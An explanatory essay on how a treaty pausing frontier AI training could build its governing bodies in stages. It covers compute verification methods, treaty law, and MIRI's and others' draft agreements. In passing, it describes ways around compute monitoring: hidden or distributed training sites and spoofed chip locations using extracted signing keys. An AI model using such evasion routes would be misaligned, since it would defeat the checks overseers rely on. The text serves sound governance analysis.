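# How a treaty pausing AI compute could build its governing bodies in stages

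## What a compute pause asks of institutions, and why they come in stages

A compute-pause treaty is an agreement between states to stop or cap AI training above a set amount of computation. No such treaty exists. The proposals come from people who fear that developers will build AI systems that nobody can control. Few governments would halt their own companies while a rival's companies carried on, so under the proposals states would stop together and check on each other. Checking requires organisations that can keep a register of the hardware, send inspectors to look at it, and settle what happens when the hardware doesn't match the register.

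Organisations like that take years to build, but a pause would need some of their work done almost immediately. Governments faced the same problem with treaties on chemical weapons and civil aviation, and in each case they set up a temporary body first and replaced it later. An AI treaty would probably start with a few borrowed officials, then move to a provisional organisation and finally a permanent one. How much each could do depends partly on AI chip technology and partly on a difficult point of treaty law.

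### Why a treaty would count chips

Developers train an AI model by passing large amounts of data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and correcting them slightly after each batch. Training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Data and algorithms matter too, but anyone can copy them, while chips sit in buildings, draw power and come from very few factories.

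The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons to check AI through computing power, or "compute". Compute is necessary for frontier training, where the amount used has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, because large clusters of chips are hard to hide. It is excludable, meaning that one party can keep chips from another, which nobody can do with a published algorithm. It is quantifiable. And it is concentrated, since one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips. The board notes that excludability also creates a problem. Some countries already use export controls to keep chips from others, so an international register of chips would be contested from the start.

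Counting needs units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as a single multiplication, and total FLOP measures the size of a training run. An H100-equivalent measures hardware: it is the computing capacity of one H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia introduced in 2022. A simple product connects them,

$$C = N \times P \times u \times t,$$

where $C$ is total FLOP, $N$ is the number of H100-equivalents, $P$ is the most operations an H100 can do in a second (about $10^{15}$ in the 16-bit number format common in training), $u$ is the share of that peak which the cluster achieves in practice, and $t$ is the running time in seconds. With $u$ at 40 percent, a plausible figure for a well-run cluster, one H100 does about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP a day. Now take a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size above which EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk.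 It needs about 289,000 chip-days. Ten thousand H100s finish it in 29 days and 5,000 in 58, while 128 of them would need a little over six years.

If states declare their compute in H100-equivalents, negotiators first have to agree on a number format. The same chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so two states' declarations can't be added together until the format is set.

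A cap in FLOP is also only a stand-in for dangerous capability, which is what the treaty's supporters care about. Scher and Thiergart (2024) make this point in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that favours an international halt, and they chose training compute partly because it is easy to reason about. Better algorithms let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations, and a model can also improve after its main training run or by using more computation when it answers. A cap that looks strict when the treaty is signed may therefore look lax two years later, and somebody will need the authority to lower it, which no group of borrowed officials will have.

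### Four jobs, ready at different times

A cap on training requires someone to declare chips, inspect sites, monitor chip use and decide on violations. States do some of this work, and the treaty authorities, the bodies that the treaty creates, do the rest.

Declarations could start soonest. Each state would report how many AI chips it has, where they are and who runs them. Scher and Thiergart would rather build on these reports and track chips through the supply chain than search for secret data centres. They argue that a covert site may be hard to spot, and that distributed training lets many small sites together train a model that would otherwise need a large one. By the arithmetic above, 5,000 chips, their example of a small-to-medium holding, could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP on their own in about two months, so the register would have to include small sites too.

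The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a further kind of declaration, in which a developer would notify its government or an international body before each large run. The company renting out the chips would check for that notice before granting access. A developer could avoid the scheme by renting in a country outside it. Still, a small office could start the work, which mostly requires forms, a secure database and staff to follow up on late filings.

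Inspectors then test the declarations. In the low-technology version, they visit a data centre, count the chips and set up cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if states let the inspectors in. In the high-technology version, a chip reports its location by answering signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply shows roughly how far the chip is from the server. That would spare states the visits, but it needs new chips or an added processor. It also fails if someone extracts the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies, because they could then make the chip appear to be anywhere.

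Monitoring what chips do is much harder than finding them, since the same chips can run a chatbot and train its successor. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data centre keeps a log of its workloads, a verifier re-runs a sample of them in a facility both sides trust, and the data centre then must show that the unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden run. A site with 100,000 H100s has 36.5 million chip-days in a year, and a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes 289,000 of them, or 0.8 percent. The verifier would have to account for more than 99 percent of the site's work to rule out such a run.

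Limiting the connections between chips might be easier. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside the group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow links can carry text, so the group can still serve users, but they can't carry the far larger flow of updates that distributed training requires. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing any code. An isolated group would again need the six years computed above for a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP, although a much lower cap would require smaller groups.

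Verification inside the hardware is further away. The UN board found expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one design, a tamper-proof processor beside each chip that records what the chip does. They think engineers could design and test it in under two years and then fit it to existing hardware, though they say most of the mechanisms they survey need years of research. Until then, they argue, physical access can often replace missing technology, and whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new hardware. The board likewise expects any scheme to begin with self-reporting and tamper-resistant logs.

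This timetable is a non-legal reason to build the institutions in stages, because a full inspectorate set up on the day of signature would have few finished instruments to use.

Responding to a suspected violation takes legal authority as well as technical skill. Suppose inspectors count 2,000 fewer chips than a state declared. The cause could be breakage, a clerical mistake, theft or a hidden training site. Technical staff can report the discrepancy and estimate how likely each explanation is. Other states may add evidence from national technical means (their own satellites, sensors and other intelligence tools). But ordering a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a site where a violation is suspected) or imposing a penalty is a decision about a sovereign state, and that state will ask who has the right to make it. Governments usually make such decisions by voting under rules that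 the accused state has accepted, which requires a treaty in force.

Secrecy affects all four jobs. The UN board warns that even basic facts, such as a data centre's location and capacity, could reveal strategic information, and governments may hesitate to give them to an office with borrowed staff and an uncertain future. An interim body would need vetted staff and secure storage before it could accept its first serious declaration.

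### The gap between signature and entry into force

Making a large treaty takes several steps. Negotiators adopt a text, and states then sign it. For most major treaties, signing only shows that a state intends to join. A state that has signed but may not yet be bound by the treaty is called a signatory. Each signatory then goes through its domestic procedure, which in the United States requires approval by two-thirds of the senators present. It ratifies the treaty by sending a formal document to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Once enough states have ratified, the treaty enters into force, meaning it becomes law for the states that have joined it. Those states are then called states parties.

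Negotiators may let a treaty take effect once a set number of states ratify it, or they may name particular states that must ratify it first. Negotiators of a compute-pause treaty would be tempted to name the United States and China, since a pause without either one would achieve little, but then either country could delay the treaty indefinitely by not ratifying it.

Even uncontroversial treaties can take more than a decade to enter into force. States adopted the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, in May 1969, and it entered into force in January 1980.

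During such a wait the organisation does not exist, because the article that creates it is not yet law. Nobody owes it money, and any inspectors would have no right to enter a building and no immunity from arrest by a host government. Meanwhile, companies can finish the training runs that the treaty will forbid, and owners can move chips before the first count. The number of chips also keeps growing, so each month of delay leaves more to count.

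### The law that fills the gap

Three articles of the Vienna Convention apply before a treaty enters into force. China is a party to the convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, though its government accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that states treat as binding.

Under Article 18, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it will not join. The duty also binds a state that has ratified and is waiting for others, as long as entry into force is not unduly delayed.

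For a compute pause, this duty would cover the most blatant conduct and perhaps little else. A signatory that shipped its chips to a non-signatory to keep them off the register would struggle to defend itself. But suppose it let a company complete a training run at ten times the future cap, a month before the cap took effect. Its lawyers would reply that the treaty forbids nothing yet. Its critics would answer that the finished weights last forever, so the run defeats the treaty's purpose. Both positions are arguable, and the body that might rule on them would not yet exist. A signatory can also leave easily. In May 2002 the United States ended its duties as a signatory of the International Criminal Court's statute with a short letter to the UN Secretary-General.

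Article 24(4) is narrower. It applies certain clauses as soon as negotiators adopt the text, because the treaty could never start without them. These clauses cover how states give their consent, what the depositary does, how and when the treaty enters into force, and "other matters arising necessarily" before it does. A lawyer could try to argue that this last phrase covers a preparatory commission, a temporary body of signatories that prepares the organisation. It would be safer for the signing conference to set up the commission by a separate resolution, which does not require ratification of the main treaty.

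Article 25 offers the most because it permits provisional application, in which states apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. The negotiating states can agree to this in the treaty itself or in some other way. Provisional application can bind even a state that never ratifies the treaty. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994, never ratified it, and gave notice in 2009 that it would not join. In 2014 an arbitral tribunal ordered it to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, on the ground that Russia had been applying the treaty provisionally. Provisional application can also last for decades. States ran world trade under the provisionally applied General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

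Any state can end provisional application for itself by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty, unless the states have agreed otherwise. Provisional application also works only as far as domestic law allows. A government can probably order its own agencies to file declarations, but letting foreign inspectors into a private company's data centre may need a statute, and a legislature that has not yet approved the treaty may be slow to pass one. Declarations and a freeze on very large training runs therefore suit early application better than a full inspection system does.

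### Three stages

These legal tools support three kinds of body. Interim staff are a small group of officials who work before any organisation exists. A provisional organisation is a temporary body that has its own staff, budget and governing organ, and does part of the work the formal organisation will later do. The formal organisation is the permanent body that the treaty creates.

| | Interim staff | Provisional organisation | Formal organisation |
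|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A political declaration, an exchange of letters, or a mandate from an existing organisation | A resolution of the signatories, plus any clauses they apply provisionally | The treaty, once in force |
| Members | The governments that sponsor the work | Signatories | States parties |
| Staff | A few dozen people at most, many on loan from governments | Its own employees, on temporary contracts | A permanent technical secretariat under a director-general |
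| Money | Voluntary gifts; lending governments go on paying salaries | An annual budget that signatories agree to share | Contributions that states parties owe under the treaty |
| Powers | Draft forms, take voluntary declarations, visit sites by invitation | Keep the register, train inspectors, inspect where states have agreed to it | Inspect by right, including challenge inspections; decide on violations |

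The formal organisation usually has two bodies besides the full meeting of its members. The executive council, a smaller group of states, governs between those meetings and would normally be the first to consider a suspected violation. The technical secretariat is the permanent professional staff, including inspectors.

The stages are not sharply separated in practice. A preparatory commission becomes a provisional organisation when it moves beyond drafting rules and renting offices and takes on some of the later organisation's work, such as running monitoring equipment. Governments can also skip a stage or give the interim work to an existing body. A body's size is a poor guide to its stage. A formal organisation with thirty inspectors could insist on entering a data centre against the host government's wishes, while a provisional one with several hundred staff might be unable to.

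### The politics in December 2026

Company leaders have moved further towards a slowdown than the most powerful governments, but they have not made a commitment that anyone could check. In September Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea but did not help work out the details (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, 2026). The industry had yet to agree on what "paced" means, and China's foreign ministry had dismissed Amodei's call as fearmongering (Leicht and Singer, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, 2026). At the UN that month, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland,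 2026), which asks UN members to explore an institution able to "enable verification". Singapore's foreign minister raised the idea of a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, but thought it "too late to call for a halt" (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). The US government opposes moves in this direction. President Trump wants to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Gold, *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, 2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser telling the Security Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and also mentions a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents. China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework, according to the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?*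 (2026). In November a UN committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and EU objections (EconoTimes, *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote*, 2026). No government appears to have tabled the text of a compute-pause treaty, and the detailed drafts, including two from MIRI, come from outside government.

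## Two draft agreements from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI published its two drafts about two months apart in 2025, and they put very different people in charge. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared in September on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction if anyone built it with methods like today's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) followed in November with a revised text, a commentary and appendices.

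The two drafts have nearly the same rules for AI. States would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and further training of existing models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and would supervise training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach the $10^{24}$ FLOP cap. The cap would set development back a little, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had already taken about $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Both drafts also restrict research into better training methods and better chips, so the treaty authorities would have to make many decisions beyond checking chip counts.

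The September drafters admit they are not well versed in international law. They call their numbers guesses, leave most details to annexes they have not written, and expect governments would in practice split the subject among several treaties.

### An agency for everyone, or a council of two

Under the September draft, the parties "hereby establish" an International Superintelligence Agency with three organs. A conference of all parties sets policy and adopts the budget. An executive council has 15 seats, of which five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten are elected by the conference by region. A technical secretariat does the daily work in seven divisions. One tracks chips, another checks how they are used, and the others handle research controls, incoming intelligence, technical reviews of AI models, administration and finance, and legal compliance.

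A note to *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty explains why the treaty has to create its own agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was already more than a decade old when states concluded the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so negotiators could give it more work. No such body exists for AI. The comparison could also support building the agency first and agreeing the main restrictions later, as governments did in the nuclear case. The September draft would do both at once.

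The November draft drops the conference. Its parties form a "coalition" with two organs, an executive council and a Coalition Technical Body. The technical body takes over the secretariat's role and keeps the same seven divisions. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, which decide by consensus and can each veto the technical body's actions. Other parties may join the council's discussions when it invites them. For most parties, the closest thing to a council seat is the representative that each party sends to the division that classifies research.

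| | September draft | November draft |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting of all parties | At least yearly, one vote each | A review conference every three years |
| Executive council | 15 members; elected ones serve two years | The United States and China at first |
| Ordinary council decisions | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing or recalling the director-general | Two-thirds of the council | Consensus of the council |
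| Budget | The conference adopts it and all parties pay | The council adopts it and council members pay |
| Exemptions from the training cap | Two-thirds of the council | The technical body, unless a council member vetoes |
| Emergency change to the cap | Director-general acts for 30 days, then a council majority must approve | Director-general acts for 30 days, then both council members must approve |
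| Amending the treaty | Every party must accept | Consensus of the council |

The five permanent members of the council in the September draft have no veto. Appointing a director-general takes ten votes, so the ten elected members could appoint one even if all five permanent members objected. Ten members also make a quorum, and changing the training cap takes only a majority of those present and voting. Six countries could therefore change the cap for the whole world even if the United States and China both opposed it.

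Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors. The comparison is strange because the board has 35 members and settles disagreements by voting. The council more closely resembles the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to handle disputes over their missile treaties. That commission could act only when both countries agreed.

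Both drafts give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once, but the position otherwise differs between them. In the November version, a single government can block an appointment but can't dismiss anyone, so a director-general whom the United States or China has come to distrust stays until the term ends. If the two countries then fail to agree on a successor, the post is empty. Neither draft provides for an acting head, and the emergency powers belong to the director-general personally.

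The agency in the September draft would collect dues from all parties on a scale derived from the UN's, under which the United States and China together pay a little over 40 percent of the regular budget. Under the November draft, those two countries would pay for everything and negotiate the split between themselves. This would spare the new organisation from collecting dues from dozens of small contributors, but either government could stop the whole budget. The draft has no rule for a year when the two don't agree on a budget, such as carrying over the previous year's figures.

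### Changing the cap overnight

When waiting would create a security risk, both the September and November drafts let the director-general immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that counts as covered, and the boundaries of restricted research. Any such change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

The power is there because better algorithms loosen a fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability drops to a third each year, and that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of 7.2. Suppose someone published another advance of that size. Models that used to need $10^{24}$ FLOP would now need

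$$\frac{10^{24}}{7.2} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{23},$$

and to keep abilities where they were, the director-general would have to lower the cap to that figure. On the report's assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), 1,000 H100s complete $10^{24}$ FLOP in under twelve days. A council that took up the question at its next monthly meeting could be too late.

On the thirty-first day, the two councils follow different rules for keeping the lower cap. In the September draft, members first seek consensus. If they have none after 24 hours, they vote, and a majority keeps the cap. In the November draft, either the United States or China can let the cap lapse by withholding approval. Neither draft stops the director-general from issuing the same emergency change again the next morning, although a council that had just refused it would be unlikely to accept that.

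After a lapse, runs below the old cap but above $10^{22}$ FLOP would still need approval in both drafts, and the technical staff could order a halt to one run or a class of runs if monitoring found worrying abilities. That order has no thirty-day limit, so it may be the stronger of the two powers. But it depends on somebody noticing the abilities, whereas a lower cap prevents the run from starting.

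Article XIV of the November text lets the technical body make routine changes to definitions unless a council member vetoes them, but it treats a lack of response to an emergency change as a refusal. If the two governments are merely slow to respond, an urgent change could therefore fail while a routine one stands.

The caps bind states, which must then bind companies. An overnight change is therefore useful only if national law already requires companies to obey the latest limit set by the treaty authorities. Legislatures would have to pass that law in advance, and some won't like letting a foreign official set the limit.

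### Amending the treaty and leaving it

Although the September draft is easy to adjust, it is almost impossible to amend. A proposed amendment needs support from a third of the parties to be formally considered, and then every party must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, parties that stay silent for 90 days count as accepting it. A single objection still blocks it, so the smallest party could stop a change to the voting rules that all the others wanted.

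The November draft goes to the other extreme, since amendments take effect for everyone once the two council members agree. Other parties may submit recommendations, but the council need not adopt them. Under the Vienna Convention, an amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, but a treaty can provide otherwise. A state joining the coalition would in effect accept in advance any amendments the United States and China later agreed on.

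A state that disliked an amendment could withdraw, but both drafts require twelve months' notice, during which it must hand over or permanently disable its covered chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. After leaving, it would still be subject to "protective actions", which can include cyberattacks and military strikes if it works towards superintelligence. The Netherlands would lose a lot by withdrawing because it is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

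The November withdrawal procedure is hard to apply to a council member, because the member keeps its vote during the notice year. A departing state may move its chips to a place that the council approves, but China or the United States could refuse every proposed destination. The remaining option would be to disable the chips permanently, which the other government could demand but not enforce.

### Six stages, with the bodies arriving at the fourth

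Appendix C of the November report describes a route from the present to the agreement. In stage one, the American and Chinese heads of state issue a joint declaration promising not to use AI for certain purposes, and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. Both governments start tracking chips and research at home, make limited declarations, and fund early work on verification. Other interested governments begin talks.

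Stage two adds secure channels between senior officials. The two governments also confidentially exchange information each year on the purpose, hardware and data centre locations of the most consequential AI systems, and each warns the other before a very large training run. Other countries start making voluntary disclosures on the same forms. In stage three, the two governments negotiate the real limits, including the training cap and the consolidation of chips, and test ways of verifying each other's chip use.

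The only item in stage four is to implement the agreement, which brings in the council, the technical body and the director-general all at once. In stage five, governments use the time gained to work on AI safety and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. Stage six is the safe introduction of superintelligence.

For three stages, national officials do everything, though some of this work would need joint staff. A test of chip-use verification, for example, would put American and Chinese technicians in the same data centre, with common procedures and probably a shared office for the results. These technicians would in effect be interim staff and obvious recruits for the later technical body, but the appendix doesn't make this link. It also gives no length for any stage and no event that would end one. The narrow US–China deal on AI incidents would fit somewhere in the first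 two stages.

Scher and colleagues call the path "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation", so it would be unfair to judge it as an incomplete plan. But MIRI's position on small steps did change. In September the drafters noted that governments might prefer to start with measures that only keep a shutdown possible, and advised against this approach because the situation was "already clearly out-of-hand". MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter restatement of the November report, includes the gradual path and concedes that states are unlikely to move directly to the agreement.

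The November report also gives figures for how much a gradual approach would weaken a compute cap. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, three years of preliminary stages divide it by 27. A cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP agreed at the end of them would allow models that would have taken $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP at the start. The decline may be faster, since a MIRI analysis published in December 2025 suggests that developers catching up with the frontier might gain as much as 60-fold in efficiency in a year. Negotiators would need to lower the cap as they went along, but no body exists in stages one to three to do this.

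### Who acts before the agreement is law

Both drafts measure their deadlines from entry into force. Parties have 120 days from that date to register and consolidate their covered clusters. Neither draft specifies what brings the agreement into force. Each has fifteen articles, the last on withdrawal, and none covers signature, ratification, a depositary or the number of states that must join.

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that doesn't say when it takes effect enters into force once all the negotiating states have consented to be bound, unless they agree otherwise. That would be close to fatal for the September draft, which aims at worldwide membership, because one hesitant parliament could hold up everyone. It might not be a problem for the November draft. If only the United States and China negotiated the first version, only those two would have to consent, and they could agree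 that signature was enough. American law would still matter, although presidents have sometimes avoided the two-thirds vote in the Senate. For example, Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on missile launchers by an ordinary joint resolution.

If the September treaty entered into force, the conference would have to meet and fill at least five elected seats before the council had a quorum. The council would then need ten votes for a director-general, who would start hiring after the 120 days had already begun. The rules for distributing the elected seats belong in Annex A, which doesn't exist. The conference adopts annexes on the council's recommendation, but the council can't be formed until the rules in Annex A have been applied. Negotiators could avoid this circularity by finishing the annex before signature, and they would probably want to finish the definition of an AI chip and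 the methods for monitoring factories by then too. Preparatory commissions ordinarily do this kind of work, but the draft doesn't provide for one.

The November council could meet on the day its two members became bound by the agreement, but it would still have no technical body. Under Appendix D of the report, international personnel would be at the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. Somebody would have to recruit, vet and train them months earlier.

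Scher and colleagues assign the work of this period to governments and companies. States would already be tracking clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents within their borders, with the closest attention to those above 10,000. They might disclose their largest sites voluntarily, and would use satellites and other intelligence to check on each other. They would also prepare buildings for relocated chips, install cameras and devices that limit the connections between chips, and train staff. Companies that expected the agreement could install the security measures themselves, so that inspectors only had to check the work. These steps are sensible, but two governments taking them separately could easily end up with incompatible cameras and different definitions of a cluster. A small joint office would be an inexpensive way to prevent that.

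### Should two governments run it?

Scher and colleagues argue mainly from power. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused and nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. The pause therefore needs both governments from the start. The September council could order either of them to act by majority vote, and it's unclear what would happen if the order affected that country's security. A rule that both the United States and China reject would probably end the pause, so the November design is more realistic on this point.

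They also argue that an agreement is quicker to adjust when fewer parties have to approve each change. This is true as long as the two agree. If they disagree, the September council votes after 24 hours, while the November council takes no action.

The authors see some merit in leaving the limits unchanged when the two governments disagree. A consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them, because either government can refuse. But a fixed cap becomes looser in effect as algorithms improve, so deadlock doesn't preserve what the governments agreed to. The ban on algorithmic research is meant to slow this loosening, and the argument for consensus depends heavily on how well the ban works. Inspectors would also find the ban harder to check than any other part of the agreement.

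Deadlock matters most when a council member is suspected of breaking the agreement. The council decides whether a party has committed a violation, and under a consensus rule the United States or China would have to agree to a finding against itself. In the September draft's council, either country would have one of fifteen votes. The November draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification, with full access to everything the technical body learns, so neither would need a council ruling to know what the other was doing. Verification alone wouldn't stop a violation, though. The remaining remedies are sanctions, withdrawal and protective actions, which a party may take before the council reviews them, again by consensus.

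The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite among their precedents, worked in a similar way. Washington and Moscow inspected each other and took disputes to a joint commission that had no tie-breaking vote. The treaty lasted 31 years, until the United States withdrew in 2019 over a Russian violation that the two had argued about for years. So a two-state arrangement can last for decades without a neutral arbiter. An AI pause would be less able to survive a long dispute, though, because a cheating state might finish a forbidden training run in weeks.

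Other governments would have a different complaint. They would have to register their chips, move some of them and restrict their scientists under rules that two countries write and can rewrite. Those that refused would lose access to advanced chips and might face sanctions or worse. MIRI answers that the council can grow and that members get supervised access to AI hardware. It also says that rich or powerful states will join only on terms that suit them, so the negotiations will settle who gets a seat. But adding a seat seems to count as a change to the governance structure, which requires an amendment and therefore the consent of both founders. MIRI has since described the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the two countries.

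The complaint is also practical, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips and China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's nuclear arrangement, in which the IAEA inspects its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. This could work, but Taiwan would be accepting controls on its most important industry from a council where it has no voice and China has a veto. If other countries can catch up in a couple of years, as the authors estimate, the founders don't have long to win over places like Taiwan.

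### Whether China would join

An equal seat and a veto give China a status few international bodies offer it. The November draft may also appeal to China commercially, because sales of AI chips between parties carry a presumption of approval. Chinese companies that now face American export controls could expect to buy chips if Washington changed its own rules to match.

But other clauses could disadvantage China. Transfers of chip-making equipment need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep the best machines out of China indefinitely. The agreement also restricts research on making better AI chips, which could prevent a country with a lagging chip industry from catching up.

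*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to use trade pressure to get a mutual one. An anecdote in a Townhall opinion column, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), suggests a deeper suspicion. When the columnist reminded a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took over a decade to build up nuclear coordination after the Cuban missile crisis, the counterpart replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The remark comes from a single unnamed person, but it shows how an American model of successful arms control might sound in China.

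American reluctance is at least as large an obstacle. Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, quotes President Trump as saying the goal must be "to dominate the future". Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their agreement. Each side can therefore find reasons in the text to think it would lose more than the other.

MIRI replies that fear can override rivalry. In *The Coalition* (2025), Abecassis compares the agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as the Western powers and the Soviet Union against Germany, or the Chinese Nationalists and Communists against Japan. He imagines that one of the two governments is fairly sure superintelligence would be fatal, while the other has enough doubt to hesitate. He grants that the comparison is imperfect, since the danger from AI is less clear and less external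 than an invading army.

Another weakness of the examples is that the alliances were short-lived. The longest on his list, between the Nationalists and the Communists, lasted ten years and ended in civil war, while MIRI wants a halt that could hold for decades. Shared fear might explain how a two-member council gets started, but the council would need something else to sustain it once the fear faded or one side decided it knew how to build superintelligence safely.

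### How the pause would end

Some people who favour a slower, supervised build-up of AI object that the agreement has no exit plan. They add that a ban on larger models would hold back safety research, because researchers learn a lot from experimenting on capable systems.

Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a safety field with a years-long record of solving problems, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. In the meantime, the technical body could exempt safety evaluations from the training cap. Scher and colleagues say that using AI systems to do the safety research quickly and avoid a long halt might work, but would be an irresponsible gamble because the early systems might not be trustworthy.

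None of these conditions appears in the articles. The agreement has unlimited duration, and it gives no body the job of certifying that the world is ready. A review conference would meet every three years with all parties invited, but the council would decide whether to end the pause. Either government could therefore keep the pause in place by itself, and the other could lawfully escape it only by withdrawing from the agreement and giving up its chips.

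## AI plans that start with smaller or existing bodies

No published AI treaty design appears to start with interim staff, then set up a provisional organisation, and then a formal one. Several plans begin with less than a full organisation, but they differ on which part to build first. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) puts a binding cap into law and leaves the agency for later talks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) begins with existing government offices and adds binding duties much later.

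### An interim treaty with a date for renegotiation

The closest match to a staged design is a plan to build advanced AI rather than halt it. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research nonprofit Forethought, contains a draft treaty under which nine founding countries, led by the United States, would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. Members would need the project's approval to train a model above $10^{27}$ FLOP, so the draft includes a compute cap and a body to run it. Forethought published the note as work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

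The draft treaty is an "interim arrangement". Its members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived. The draft has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline.

Forethought took the idea from Intelsat, which a group of governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States held 60.1 percent of the votes at first, though important decisions needed a larger majority. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, the United States got favourable terms quickly by committing to renegotiate them. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the globe by 1969. Talks on the definitive agreements began that year, and they took effect in 1973. In the interim, a committee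 of investors governed Intelsat, and Comsat, an American company, managed the satellites. The definitive agreements added an assembly of governments, a board of governors and eventually a director-general with a separate staff.

A compute pause could use the same bargain. The United States and China might run the first years by themselves, as in MIRI's November draft, in return for a fixed date on which other countries get a say. But whoever controls amendments during the interim period can also shape the permanent terms, and Forethought's draft handles this badly. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, the other founders 15 percent, and countries that keep to the rules 10 percent. Outside investors could buy the remaining 23 percent, but companies would get no votes. If companies bought all of it, and only voting shares counted, the American share of the vote would be

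$$\frac{52}{52 + 15 + 10} \approx 67.5\%,$$

just over the two-thirds needed to amend the treaty. The note's main text avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, but the draft treaty leaves that condition out.

### A cap without an agency

Miotti's treaty would enter into force 60 days after the second state ratified it. Each party would then have to prohibit the development, possession and use of AI systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP, and regulate those above $10^{21}$. The parties would also report where they keep large concentrations of advanced chips, open a hotline between leaders, protect whistleblowers, and test emergency plans for stopping a training run. They would have to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, but the treaty sets no deadline for that.

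This is quick to start, but it gives national regulators a great deal of work at once. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, twenty times the cap. Because the ban covers possession and use, a party would have to withdraw GPT-4, released in 2023, and many later models from service. The lower threshold covers far smaller models. GPT-2, from 2019, took about $2 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP and would need regulation, and a single H100 running at the rate assumed earlier reaches $10^{21}$ FLOP in 29 days.

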